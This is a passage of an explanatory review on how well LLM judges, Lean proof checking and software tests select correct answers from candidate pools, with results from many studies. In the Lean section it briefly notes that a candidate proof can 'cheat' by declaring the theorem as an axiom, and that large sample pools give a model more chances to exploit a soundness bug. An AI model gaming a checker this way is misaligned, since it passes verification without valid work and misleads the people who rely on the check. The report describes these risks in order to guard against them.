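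Errors in the labels may make the main result look worse than it is. Landesberg notes that the labels only approximate true quality. Random label errors inflate the oracle's apparent gain, which lowers recovery. These errors also weaken the within-prompt correlation more than the global one, because averaging over a prompt's responses cancels some of the error.

However, noisy labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 MATH problems where each solution was either correct or incorrect. Only 30% of the variance in correctness came from differences between problems. The two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, but recovery was still only 30%.

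The main experiment also differs from ordinary repeated sampling because its candidates came from several models and sets of instructions. In a pilot with four fresh samples from a single model, GPT-4.1-mini had a global correlation of 0.70 with a stronger judge's labels but a recovery of only 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

### Preferences lost in tied scores

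Because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied, compared with 16.1% for the labels. When the judge gave different scores, it agreed with the labels on 67.6% of pairs. Counting each tie as half right reduces that to 55.2%, which is close to chance. At least two responses shared the top score on 99% of prompts in a subsample of 500, so the final choice nearly always involved a random draw.

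To test whether the judge had a preference between tied responses, Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, with the option of declaring a tie.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the labels, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the labels, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

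In 3,662 pairs, the judge gave both responses the same score when it rated them separately, but the labels favoured one. When it compared the responses directly, it chose one in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

Landesberg cautions that the 61.2% recovery can't be compared with the 21.0% from the main experiment, because choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four. Landesberg also notes that the pairs included 500 controls that matched an ordinary response with a deliberately bad one, and that near-perfect accuracy on these raised overall recovery. The two columns of the table can still be compared with each other because they cover the same pairs.

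The improvement did not carry over to a stricter test in which the judge compared every pair among four candidates. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on 100 prompts was 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. GPT-5's recovery on 40 prompts was 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. These samples are small, but the results are a reason to test a judge with the number of candidates it will have to choose among, even if it does well on pairs.

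### Small judges that looked like large ones

Zhou and colleagues designed their benchmark, JETTS, to test judges on selection directly. It covers ten judge models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and eight generators with 6.7 to 72 billion. Four generators attempted every task, two attempted only mathematics, and two attempted only code. Each pool had ten responses to one query, one from greedy decoding and nine sampled at a temperature of 1.0. They measured recovery against the greedy response.

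With pairwise judging, recovery was highest for instruction following, lower but mostly positive for mathematics, and mostly negative for code. Results also differed within each area. On average, judges helped on GSM8K and MATH but not on CHAMP, another mathematics benchmark. No judge reliably beat majority vote on GSM8K or MATH.

The good results on instruction following depend partly on the grader. Judges helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo picks the better response, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows the instructions. Success on AlpacaEval may therefore partly reflect preferences that language models share.

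JETTS also separated judges that scored similarly on RewardBench. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic, a judge trained to compare responses, was only 4% less accurate on RewardBench than the 70-billion version. On JETTS, the smaller version's average recovery was 0.039 and the larger version's was 0.177. Zhou and colleagues suggest that style is part of the reason. RewardBench pairs responses from different models, so a judge can often find the better one from its formatting or tone. JETTS candidates come from a single generator, so they offer fewer such clues.

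The greedy baseline makes this contrast look larger than it is. Both judges did clearly better than a random pick, which averaged −0.193. If the averages came from a single pool, recovery over a random candidate would be about 19% for the small judge and 31% for the large one. The top models on RewardBench also exceed 95% accuracy, where a 4% difference can be a large share of the remaining errors. Still, someone who chose the small judge to save computation would have given up much of the available improvement.

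### Choosing among planted errors

A selection test can show that a judge does badly without showing which mistakes it overlooked. For *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for information and write reports with citations. They had a language model take a recorded run or finished report and insert one specific flaw, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators then checked every pair of original and altered versions.

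Judges scored the original and flawed versions separately and succeeded only if the original scored higher. The best judge for each type of flaw succeeded on 45.7% of pairs with a reasoning flaw, 54.5% with a tool-use flaw and 47.5% with a flaw in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so a result below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than guessing. The judge Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, which suggests that it almost always gave both versions the same score.

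In the best-of-N test, judges had to score the original above four to seven flawed versions of it. They were less accurate than on single pairs, especially when comparing whole research processes instead of final reports. Part of this drop is expected because the task is harder. If there were four flawed versions and a judge had an independent 55% chance of ranking the original above each one, it would rank the original first only 9% of the time. Single-pair accuracy therefore overstates how often judges find the best candidate, but the drop doesn't show that they become less perceptive when there are more candidates.

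The planted errors also show which kinds of error a judge tends to miss. GPT-5.4 detected 10 of 11 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool, but only 20 of 54 in which a claim had no proper support in the sources. A selection test on natural candidates would combine such failures into one number. But natural candidates usually differ in many ways at once, so results on minimally edited copies may not carry over to them.

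### Whether benchmark scores predict selection gains

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this question in *RewardBench 2*. In most of their benchmark, a judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so the benchmark is itself a small selection test. They ran 113 reward models on it, then had each select from 16 responses by a single generator on seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and their average results after selection had a correlation of 0.87. All the reward models chose from the same pools, so any difference in their results was a difference in the gap.

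The correlation is good evidence that a benchmark can separate strong reward models from weak ones. It is weaker evidence that a benchmark can distinguish models of similar quality, because a wide range of scores makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlation also averages over tasks, and it was weaker for IFEval and for PopQA, a set of factual questions. Malik and colleagues tested only one generator and one pool size.

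Two earlier papers found the same general pattern. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models that scored higher on its benchmark also produced larger best-of-N gains in mathematics and code, again with one generator. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy tended to select better responses from 32 candidates, but that models with similar accuracy could produce noticeably different results.

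The relationship appears weaker when quality depends on individual taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' rankings on three benchmarks of personal preference with their rankings in best-of-N selection. The rank correlations were 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six models, which would be too few to distinguish any of the correlations from zero.

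These results suggest that an agreement benchmark is a reasonable way to narrow a long list of judges, particularly if it uses several hard alternatives per prompt. Choosing between the remaining judges still requires a selection test, as does estimating how much of the coverage one of them will turn into correct answers.

### Limits of selection tests

Changing the candidate pool can greatly change a judge's result on a selection test, and easy candidates can inflate both selection and agreement scores. Landesberg also had a deliberately bad response for each prompt. Including these responses raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.0% to 67.2% and its global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although its ability to separate the four ordinary responses was unchanged.

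In the mathematics part of JETTS, recovery increased with the size of the judge relative to the generator. Average recovery was negative when the judge was about a tenth of the generator's size. A small judge may therefore be useful with a small generator but harmful with a large one.

Which of two judges is better can also depend on k. Suppose 10% of the candidates for a problem are correct. Judge A accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, while judge B accepts 50% and 1%. A selector picks at random from the accepted candidates, or from the whole pool if the judge accepts none.

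| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy, ties counted as half | 90.0% | 74.5% |
| Selection accuracy, k = 5 | 31.9% | 26.1% |
| Selection accuracy, k = 50 | 50.0% | 80.9% |

Judge A is better on pairs and in small pools because it rarely rejects a correct candidate. Iyengar proves that with few candidates, selection works almost as well as if the judge never accepted a wrong one. With many candidates, the wrong ones a judge accepts limit how accurate selection can be, and judge B accepts far fewer of them.

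The gain also depends on k. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), judges selected answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions. Selection improved on a single response by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 points with 40. A language model graded the answers, so some of that improvement may come from errors it shares with the judges.

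Selection tests also reveal little about calibration, or how often answers with a given score are correct. Adding 20 points to the score of every candidate for one problem doesn't change which candidate wins. But if a system returns any answer that scores above 80, the extra points could make it return a wrong answer where it should have returned none. For that use, a given score has to mean the same thing on different problems.

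A reward model that selects well isn't necessarily good for training either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-N, but that a less accurate one can work better in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found a similar difference in practice when they trained models with 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results, provided they were a good match for the model being trained. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the model being trained came from different base models.

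A judging method with lower agreement scores can still train better models. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that gave true-or-false verdicts with judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than its verdicts did in all four settings. Training with the ratings still produced better models in seven of eight comparisons, possibly because the ratings left fewer ties.

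### Matching the test to the use

Landesberg recommends global agreement for comparing whole models across many prompts, and recovery for choosing among responses to one prompt. The other studies suggest tests for further uses.

| Use of the judge | Main test | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one of k candidates | Selection test with the intended generator and k | Share of ties and within-prompt correlation |
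| Comparing whole models across many prompts | Global agreement with reference labels | Bias towards a particular model's style |
| Narrowing down a long list of judges | Benchmark with several hard alternatives per prompt | Small selection test on the best few |
| Deciding whether to return an answer at all | Share of correct answers at each score | Wrong answers accepted on hard problems |
| Finding which errors a judge overlooks | Pairs with planted errors | Errors in natural responses |
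| Providing rewards for training | A trial training run | Match between the reward model and the model in training |

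## Mathematical proofs with and without a proof checker

Mathematicians and language models can write a proof in a formal language, where a program checks every step, or in ordinary language, where someone has to judge whether it is correct. Proofs offer the closest comparison between an exact checker and a judge because the underlying work is the same either way.

### What Lean checks

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check has so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians.

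A Lean file contains a statement, which is the claim written as code, and a proof, which is code meant to establish it. Programming languages have types, such as numbers and text. In Lean, each statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Lean checks a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the statement. If the proof skips a case or uses a theorem without meeting its conditions, the types don't match and the code doesn't compile. A proof can cite results from Mathlib, a shared library that, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

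Given a formal statement and k candidate proofs, a selector can compile the candidates in Lean one by one and return the first that passes. Lean is then an accept-or-reject judge with t = 1 and f = 0, so any accepted candidate is correct, even when correct candidates are rare, and selection accuracy equals coverage at every k.

This is partly true by definition, because the same program acts as both the exact checker and the answer key. If a valid proof takes too long to compile, for example, it counts as a failure in both curves.

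### The same proofs with Lean and without it

In their 2024 experiments, Brown and colleagues had two Llama-3 models write 10,000 candidate Lean proofs for each of 130 problems from MiniF2F, a collection of formalized mathematics problems. All 130 were formal versions of MATH problems. Coverage rose with the number of samples, and both models eventually solved more problems than GPT-4o, then a much stronger model, did in a single attempt. For the same amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter model always covered more problems than the 70-billion-parameter one. Because Lean can check proofs automatically, every gain in coverage was also a gain in solved problems. On the MATH word problems, by contrast, the same two models' judge-selected accuracy levelled off at around 100 samples.

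The tasks differ in more than the checker, since a formal statement usually contains the answer and requires only a proof. Sunkaraneni and colleagues made a more direct comparison by having a judge choose among Lean proofs without seeing whether they compiled. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, wrote five complete proof attempts for each of 164 problems in the miniF2F-hard set. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, then chose one per problem. The researchers used Lean's results only to grade these choices afterwards.

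| Way of choosing a proof | Problems solved, of 164 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A single proof | about 32 | 19.5% |
| Judge without Lean's results, k = 5 | 41 | 25.0% |
| Lean, k = 5 (equal to coverage) | 53 | 32.3% |

The judge recovered 43% of the possible gain and picked an invalid proof on 12 problems where a valid one was available. Its advantage over a single proof is uncertain, because a judge with no real advantage would produce a result at least this extreme about 6% of the time (p = 0.064).

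The judge also wrote about 98,000 tokens per problem, compared with 42,000 for the prover. Part of the judge's difficulty may be specific to Lean code, where one wrong theorem name stops a proof from compiling even if the mathematical idea is sound. The experiment may therefore underestimate how well the judge recognises good mathematics.

With Lean available, the prover's success rate rises from 19.5% with one proof attempt to 32.3% with five, as shown in the first and last rows. These results are for a small model on difficult problems. Larger systems can now formalize some of the best-known theorems in mathematics.

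A judge can sometimes match a checker, but it can use many more tokens. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tested Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in which a program can check a plan. The first of five plans worked in 59.5% of cases. Selection with either the judges or the checker raised this to 99.0%, so the judges closed the gap. Generating and judging the plans took 113.7 million tokens, while generating them for the checker took 18.1 million.

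### What the checker leaves open

Compiling code is only part of verifying a mathematical claim. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, which announces a public registry of Lean-verified mathematics, lists three things to check:

- the proof compiles;
- the proof contains no cheats, such as extra axioms;
- the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A candidate could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, so a selector must also check which axioms each candidate uses.

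The third check is harder to automate. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

If a theorem is formalized incorrectly, the formal statement may have no valid proof. A model could then fail a million times, and its zero coverage would look like a weakness in the model. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a formal statement contains contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and Lean will accept a short proof that has nothing to do with the intended theorem. Neither mistake creates a gap between coverage and selected accuracy, because both are measured against the same formal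 statement. A gap of zero therefore shows that the selector chose a passing proof whenever there was one, but it doesn't show that those proofs establish the intended theorems.

An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original claim by reading it, but some statements are very long because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. According to Xena, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the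 best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable evidence, since many mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove, but it wouldn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

Lean can also contain errors. Xena mentions a recent soundness bug, a flaw that could let Lean accept an invalid proof. Such flaws are much rarer than a judge's mistakes, but large pools of samples give a model more chances to exploit one.

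### The cost of formalizing

Until recently, the main obstacle was the work of turning an ordinary proof into a formal one. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and half a million lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, about five times the length of Mathlib. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers.

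Checking a very long proof still takes considerable computing power. Xena reports that compiling the Fermat proof ran out of memory at first and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That is manageable for one proof, but a selector may have to compile many candidates before finding one that passes.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but oppose doing it as quickly as possible. They think a poorly executed effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

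### Judging proofs in ordinary language

Most proofs are still written only in ordinary language, and checking the final answer helps little in grading them. One competition problem asks for every polynomial that turns repunits (numbers such as 1, 11 and 111) into repunits. *Proof-RM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model's solution that gives the right family of polynomials and then asserts, with almost no argument, that there are no others. A grader who checked only the formula would mark the solution correct, although it leaves out half of the proof.

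Some benchmarks avoid this difficulty by converting proof problems into questions with short answers, such as whether a theorem is true or which bound holds in an inequality. Yang and colleagues tested how easy the answers are to guess. A student with modest competition experience scored 84% on one benchmark with a minute per question, mostly by trying special values. The student scored 70% on another with five minutes per question. Such questions can be graded exactly, but they don't test whether a model can write a proof.

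Yang and colleagues instead trained a judge, ProofVerifier, to read a whole proof and decide whether it is correct. Labelling enough proofs by hand would have been too expensive, so they had three language models check each proof a total of five times and kept it only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, model and method of writing the proof. Yang and colleagues rejected 12 of the 30 combinations because the unanimous verdicts matched the human ones too rarely. In the worst combination, the verdicts matched on only 9 of 18 proofs.

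They tested the finished judge on 238 proofs that people had labelled, 141 of them correct. The 8-billion-parameter version was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the model it started from, and a 32-billion version reached 82.4%. Yang and colleagues also report accuracy on different kinds of wrong proof, which makes it possible to work out the acceptance rates:

| | Original 8B model | ProofVerifier-8B |
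|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | about 91% | about 90% |
| Wrong proofs accepted | about 56% | about 43% |

Training made the judge reject more wrong proofs without rejecting many more correct ones, but it still accepted more than two in five wrong proofs. If these rates held on a problem where 10% of the candidates were correct, an accepted proof would be correct 19% of the time. Combining several verdicts into a finer score could improve on this, provided the judge didn't make the same mistakes each time.

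The judge's accuracy also depended on how the proofs were written. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the test proofs in other styles while keeping their logical structure. ProofVerifier-8B's accuracy fell to 68.5% on textbook-style proofs, 67.5% on research-style proofs and 58.2% on the terse style of mathematics forums. A judge that accepted every proof would have scored 59.2%. Some of the terse versions may have left out steps that a strict reader would require, so the judge's errors may not explain the whole drop.

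Results can also change when the proofs come from another source. The Open Proof Corpus is a collection of model-written proofs with expert labels, about 3,000 of which were used to train a judge, OPC-R1-8B. OPC-R1-8B and the other 8-billion-parameter judge started from the same model.

| Judge | Yang and colleagues' proofs | Open Proof Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 64.6% | 82.0% |
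| ProofVerifier-8B | 76.8% | 75.7% |

OPC-R1-8B was the best judge on proofs like those it had trained on and the worst on the others. Yang and colleagues designed one of the two tests, and that test may favour their own judge. Still, the reversal is large enough to be another reason to test a judge on proofs from the generator it will be used with.

### Choosing among 48 proofs

Yang and colleagues also tested selection on 18 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, with 48 candidate proofs for each. Human labels for all 864 proofs served as the answer key. ProofVerifier-8B chose better proofs than the model it started from and was competitive with commercial judges.

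This is direct evidence that training on proof checking improves selection, but the test is too small to measure the gap precisely. If a judge solved 70% of the problems at k = 48, the 95% interval would be roughly plus or minus 21 points. Comparisons between judges are somewhat more precise because they all chose from the same pools.

The pools also differ from ordinary repeated sampling because six models wrote the proofs, so a judge could do better by recognising the style of the strongest one. Yang and colleagues removed problems that were too easy or too hard, which leaves those where selection matters most. The gap on these 18 problems is therefore a poor estimate of the gap across a whole competition.

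The answer key may contain mistakes too. Two undergraduates labelled each proof, and a third settled disagreements. The work took about 90 hours in total, or roughly three minutes per reading, which is quick for a competition proof.

### Formalizing the candidates

Where judges are this lenient, a selector could try to formalize each ordinary-language proof and return one that Lean accepts. Assuming the formal statement is right and the translation follows the candidate's argument, it would almost never accept a wrong proof. However, it would miss correct proofs that it failed to formalize. If it succeeds with a fraction t of the correct proofs, its accuracy on a problem with success rate p is

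1 − (1 − pt)ᵏ

This is the coverage formula with a lower success rate. Suppose 10% of candidates are correct and the selector can formalize only 30% of those. The table compares this selector with a judge that has ProofVerifier-8B's acceptance rates and picks at random among the proofs it accepts. Both selectors return nothing if they accept no proof.

| k | Coverage | Formalizing each candidate | Judge |
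|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 26.3% | 19.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 78.2% | 19.0% |

The judge does better than formalization with one candidate because it rarely rejects a correct proof. Formalization overtakes it as the pool grows, because another correct proof can replace one that fails to formalize, while extra samples don't make the judge's accepted proofs more reliable. This depends on formalization failures being independent. If Mathlib lacks a definition that every correct proof needs, all the attempts may fail, however many candidates there are.

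### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, including some proofs that had been checked with a proof checker and some that had not. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

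About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena reports that the three withdrawn ones did not. The withdrawals are therefore no evidence against Lean, and only weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable. All three came from a single error, and an error in a random manuscript would have had about a 55% chance of falling in one without Lean code. A better reason to trust checked proofs is that Lean will not compile a proof that depends on a wrong sign.

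That protection covers only what the code states. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with accompanying Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One manuscript states Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, as its main theorem, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw the Lean code might assume that Lean had checked the main result. When Xena's post appeared in November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers' claims across the release, although the post's author had no reason to expect failures.

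## Software tasks and the quality of their tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Unlike a Lean proof check, it covers only the cases someone thought of, so a program can pass every test and still fail in use. A test can also demand something the task never mentioned and reject a program that works. Code therefore lies between formal proofs and proofs in ordinary language. The size of the coverage-selection gap depends on which tests the selector may run:

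- Hidden tests grade the candidates after the selector has chosen. They are the answer key.
- Visible tests come with the task, such as the worked examples in a contest problem.
- Model-written tests come from a language model that has read the task description.

A selector that could run the hidden tests would have no gap. The other two kinds of test behave like an accept-or-reject judge, because they can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

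### Coverage on real software issues

SWE-bench is a collection of issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The hidden tests come from the project's own fix. Some check that the patch resolves the issue, and others check that it hasn't broken anything that worked before.

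In 2024 Brown and colleagues had the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct make 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 issues that require changes to only one file. With one attempt per issue, the model solved 15.9% of the issues, and with 250 attempts it solved 56% at least once. The best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt per issue.

The 56% is coverage under the grading tests. Developers usually write a fix and its tests together, so someone with a new issue doesn't yet have tests that could identify the one working patch among 250.

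The same caution applies to the paper's cost comparison. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and covered 29.62% of the issues. One attempt per issue cost $39 and solved 24.00% with GPT-4o, and cost $51 and solved 26.70% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The DeepSeek model solves more issues than the other two only if a selector can identify its successful attempts. If a random pick is correct 15.9% of the time, the selector would need a recovery of 59% to match GPT-4o and 79% to match Claude, and running it would add to the cost.

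### Flaky and faulty tests

Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had flaky test suites, which can give different results for the same patch. Some of these suites occasionally failed even the reference solution. Two of the issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sorted the items and passed reliably, while some of the model's patches left them unsorted and passed only on some runs.

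Repeated sampling gives flawed patches more chances to pass flaky tests by luck, so an issue can count toward coverage even when every patch has the same flaw. The effect was small in this experiment, as Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing the issues with flaky tests.

The hidden tests in CodeContests, the collection of programming problems released with AlphaCode, can reject correct programs. Of the 122 test problems that came with Python solutions listed as correct, 35 (29%) had at least one listed solution that failed the hidden tests. Some problems allow several right outputs for the same input, but the tests accept only one of them. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's own rules, such as a zero where the description promises a positive number, because a program generated them by altering existing inputs.

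A correct program can still pass on many of these 35 problems if it happens to produce the expected output. But when a pool contains two correct programs and the tests accept only one, a judge that picks the other is marked wrong. Tests that reject correct programs therefore lower coverage on some problems and widen the gap on others.

### Five ways to pick from the same programs

Hu compared visible tests, model-written tests and language-model judges as selectors on the same pools of programs. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,055 programming problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote five programs for each problem in each of three rounds. The comparison covers the 2,888 pools for which every selector had a result.

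| Way of choosing | Accuracy | Raw gap in points | Recovery over the first candidate | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 72.33% | 11.74 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller LLM from another family | 74.31% | 9.76 | 17% | 175 | 118 |
| Model-written tests | 75.03% | 9.04 | 23% | 80 | 2 |
| LLM from the same family | 75.83% | 8.24 | 30% | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests | 80.47% | 3.60 | 69% | 235 | 0 |
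| Oracle (coverage) | 84.07% | 0.00 | 100% | 339 | 0 |

Every row uses the same generator and programs, but the gap ranges from 3.60 to 9.76 points depending on the selector. Selecting with the public tests closed most of the gap and never replaced a correct first candidate with a wrong one. This is expected because a program that passes the hidden tests will normally pass the public ones too.

However, the selector has an unfair advantage if some of the public tests are also in the grading suite. Hu checked for overlap on only 50 problems and treats the result as an upper limit for this kind of selector.

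Model-written tests and the same-family LLM differed in accuracy by less than a point, with a 95% interval of −0.38 to 2.01 points for the LLM's advantage. Hu had predicted before the experiment that the tests would do better. The LLM rescued 59% of the pools where the first program was wrong and another was right, but it also replaced 4.69% of the correct first programs with wrong ones. Without those replacements, its accuracy would have been 79.2%, close to that of the public tests. The model-written tests replaced only 0.10% of the correct first programs with wrong ones, but they rescued fewer than half as many pools.

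The tests had a low harm rate partly because they often didn't affect which program was chosen. When no program passed, the selector kept the first one. The model produced tests for 77% of all 3,165 pools, including those outside the main comparison, but at least one program passed them in only 36% of all pools. In 1,312 pools, none of the five programs passed the tests. Since about 84% of pools contained a correct program, many of these tests must have rejected a correct one.

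### How well the tests agree with the grader

Hu also used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to compare the tests' verdicts with the official grade for each of the 14,440 programs. The MCC is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship.

| | Public tests | Model-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the official grade | 92.98% | 53.05% |
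| MCC | 0.825 | 0.248 |

If the other four programs in each pool were right about as often as the first, accepting every program would match the grade about 72% of the time. The model-written tests matched it less often but still had a positive MCC, which suggests that they were far too strict. If 72% of programs were correct, the tests' agreement rate and MCC imply that they accepted roughly 40% of correct programs and 15% of wrong ones. A pass would then multiply a program's odds of being correct by nearly 3, but a failure would reduce them by only about 30%, so failures would give a selector little information.

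Writing good tests for whole software projects is also difficult. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates model-written tests using 82,579 patches that coding agents wrote for 619 tasks. The usual check on a test suite is that it fails on the faulty code and passes once the reference patch is applied. The best system's tests met this standard on 59.29% of tasks, but they also accepted the correct agent patches and rejected the incorrect ones on only 9.21%.

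The standard behind the 9.21% figure is demanding, because a test suite can help a selector without classifying the patches correctly. Even so, the drop from 59.29% shows that a suite can correctly identify one known solution and still classify others poorly. Lu and colleagues describe a training method that improved test writing, roughly tripling the share of tasks that met the stricter standard, and also helped models repair code.

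A judge can sometimes select programs as well as public tests do. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used the same generator on 258 LiveCodeBench problems, again with five programs each. A single program was correct 70.2% of the time, and coverage was 81.0%. Filtering with the public tests and having a language model compare the programs in pairs both gave 75.2%, which closed 46% of the gap. The judge accounted for about three quarters of all the tokens used, while running the public tests required none. The experiments used different problems and prompted the judge differently, and either difference could explain why the judge did better against the tests here than in Hu's experiment.

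### Choosing among patches

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers screened for faults. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Sunkaraneni and colleagues generated patches with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Selecting from eight patches raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.4%, while coverage was 79.0%.

GPT-5.4 nano selected among the patches with no tests to run. It read the issue with one patch at a time and gave each patch five accept-or-reject verdicts. It then discarded patches with no accepting verdict and compared the rest in pairs. This filter raised the result from 75.8% to 76.4%. Requiring five accepting verdicts lowered it to 76.0%, because the stricter rule also removed some working patches.

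Generation was the larger limit, since 105 of the 118 failures (89%) had no passing patch in the pool and only 13 were selection mistakes. Sampling more from the same model would not have helped much, because going from eight patches to 16 covered only one more task, bringing coverage to 79.2%.

This balance depends on the generator. The paper also applied pairwise comparison alone, with three votes per pair, to pools from four models.

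| Generator, k = 8 | Random candidate | Selected | Coverage | Recovery | Failures with no passing patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% | 71% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% | 65% |

Coverage differs by less than five points across the four models, but the accuracy of the selected patch differs by almost 15. For Gemma-4-31B, the selector missed a passing patch on 13.8% of all tasks, which is about a third of its failures. A better selector would therefore help Gemma-4-31B much more than GPT-5.4 nano.

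Picking the shortest patch solved 62.8% of tasks on the Gemma pools and beat the judge. On the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pools, the same rule solved 29.4%, far below a random pick. Someone who tried the rule on one generator could therefore be badly misled about how well it works on another.

A selector can gain even more when the generator is weaker. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports results for 16 patches per task from two older Qwen models. For one model, a random patch solved 22.6% of tasks and coverage was 51.4%. For the other, the figures were 39.6% and 65.6%.

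With stronger models, a selector has less to gain but can still miss most of it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* used one patch per task from each of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models solved 76.1% of tasks on average, and at least one of them succeeded on 84.4%. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked a passing patch on 78.2% of tasks. That was 25% of the possible gain over a random pick, and only 1.4 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 solved alone. Because the patches came from three different models, these results don't measure repeated sampling from one model.

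### A verifier that reads the answer key

Running a project's tests requires a working copy of the project and all the software it depends on, which can be difficult to set up. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict what a program or test would output, so that researchers could train coding agents without running the code. One of these models, SWR-32B, predicts the result of the final tests by writing a simulated test report and then giving a verdict of pass or fail.

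They also used SWR-32B to choose among eight patches per task on SWE-bench Verified. The model judged each patch three times, and they chose the patch with the highest average score. They compared SWR-32B with two earlier learned verifiers, which read the record of an agent's work and turn the probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" into a score.

| Selector, k = 8 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No selection (one patch) | 55.0% |
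| R2E-Gym-Verifier-14B | 59.4% |
| OpenHands-32B-Verifier | 59.6% |
| SWR-32B | 68.2% |

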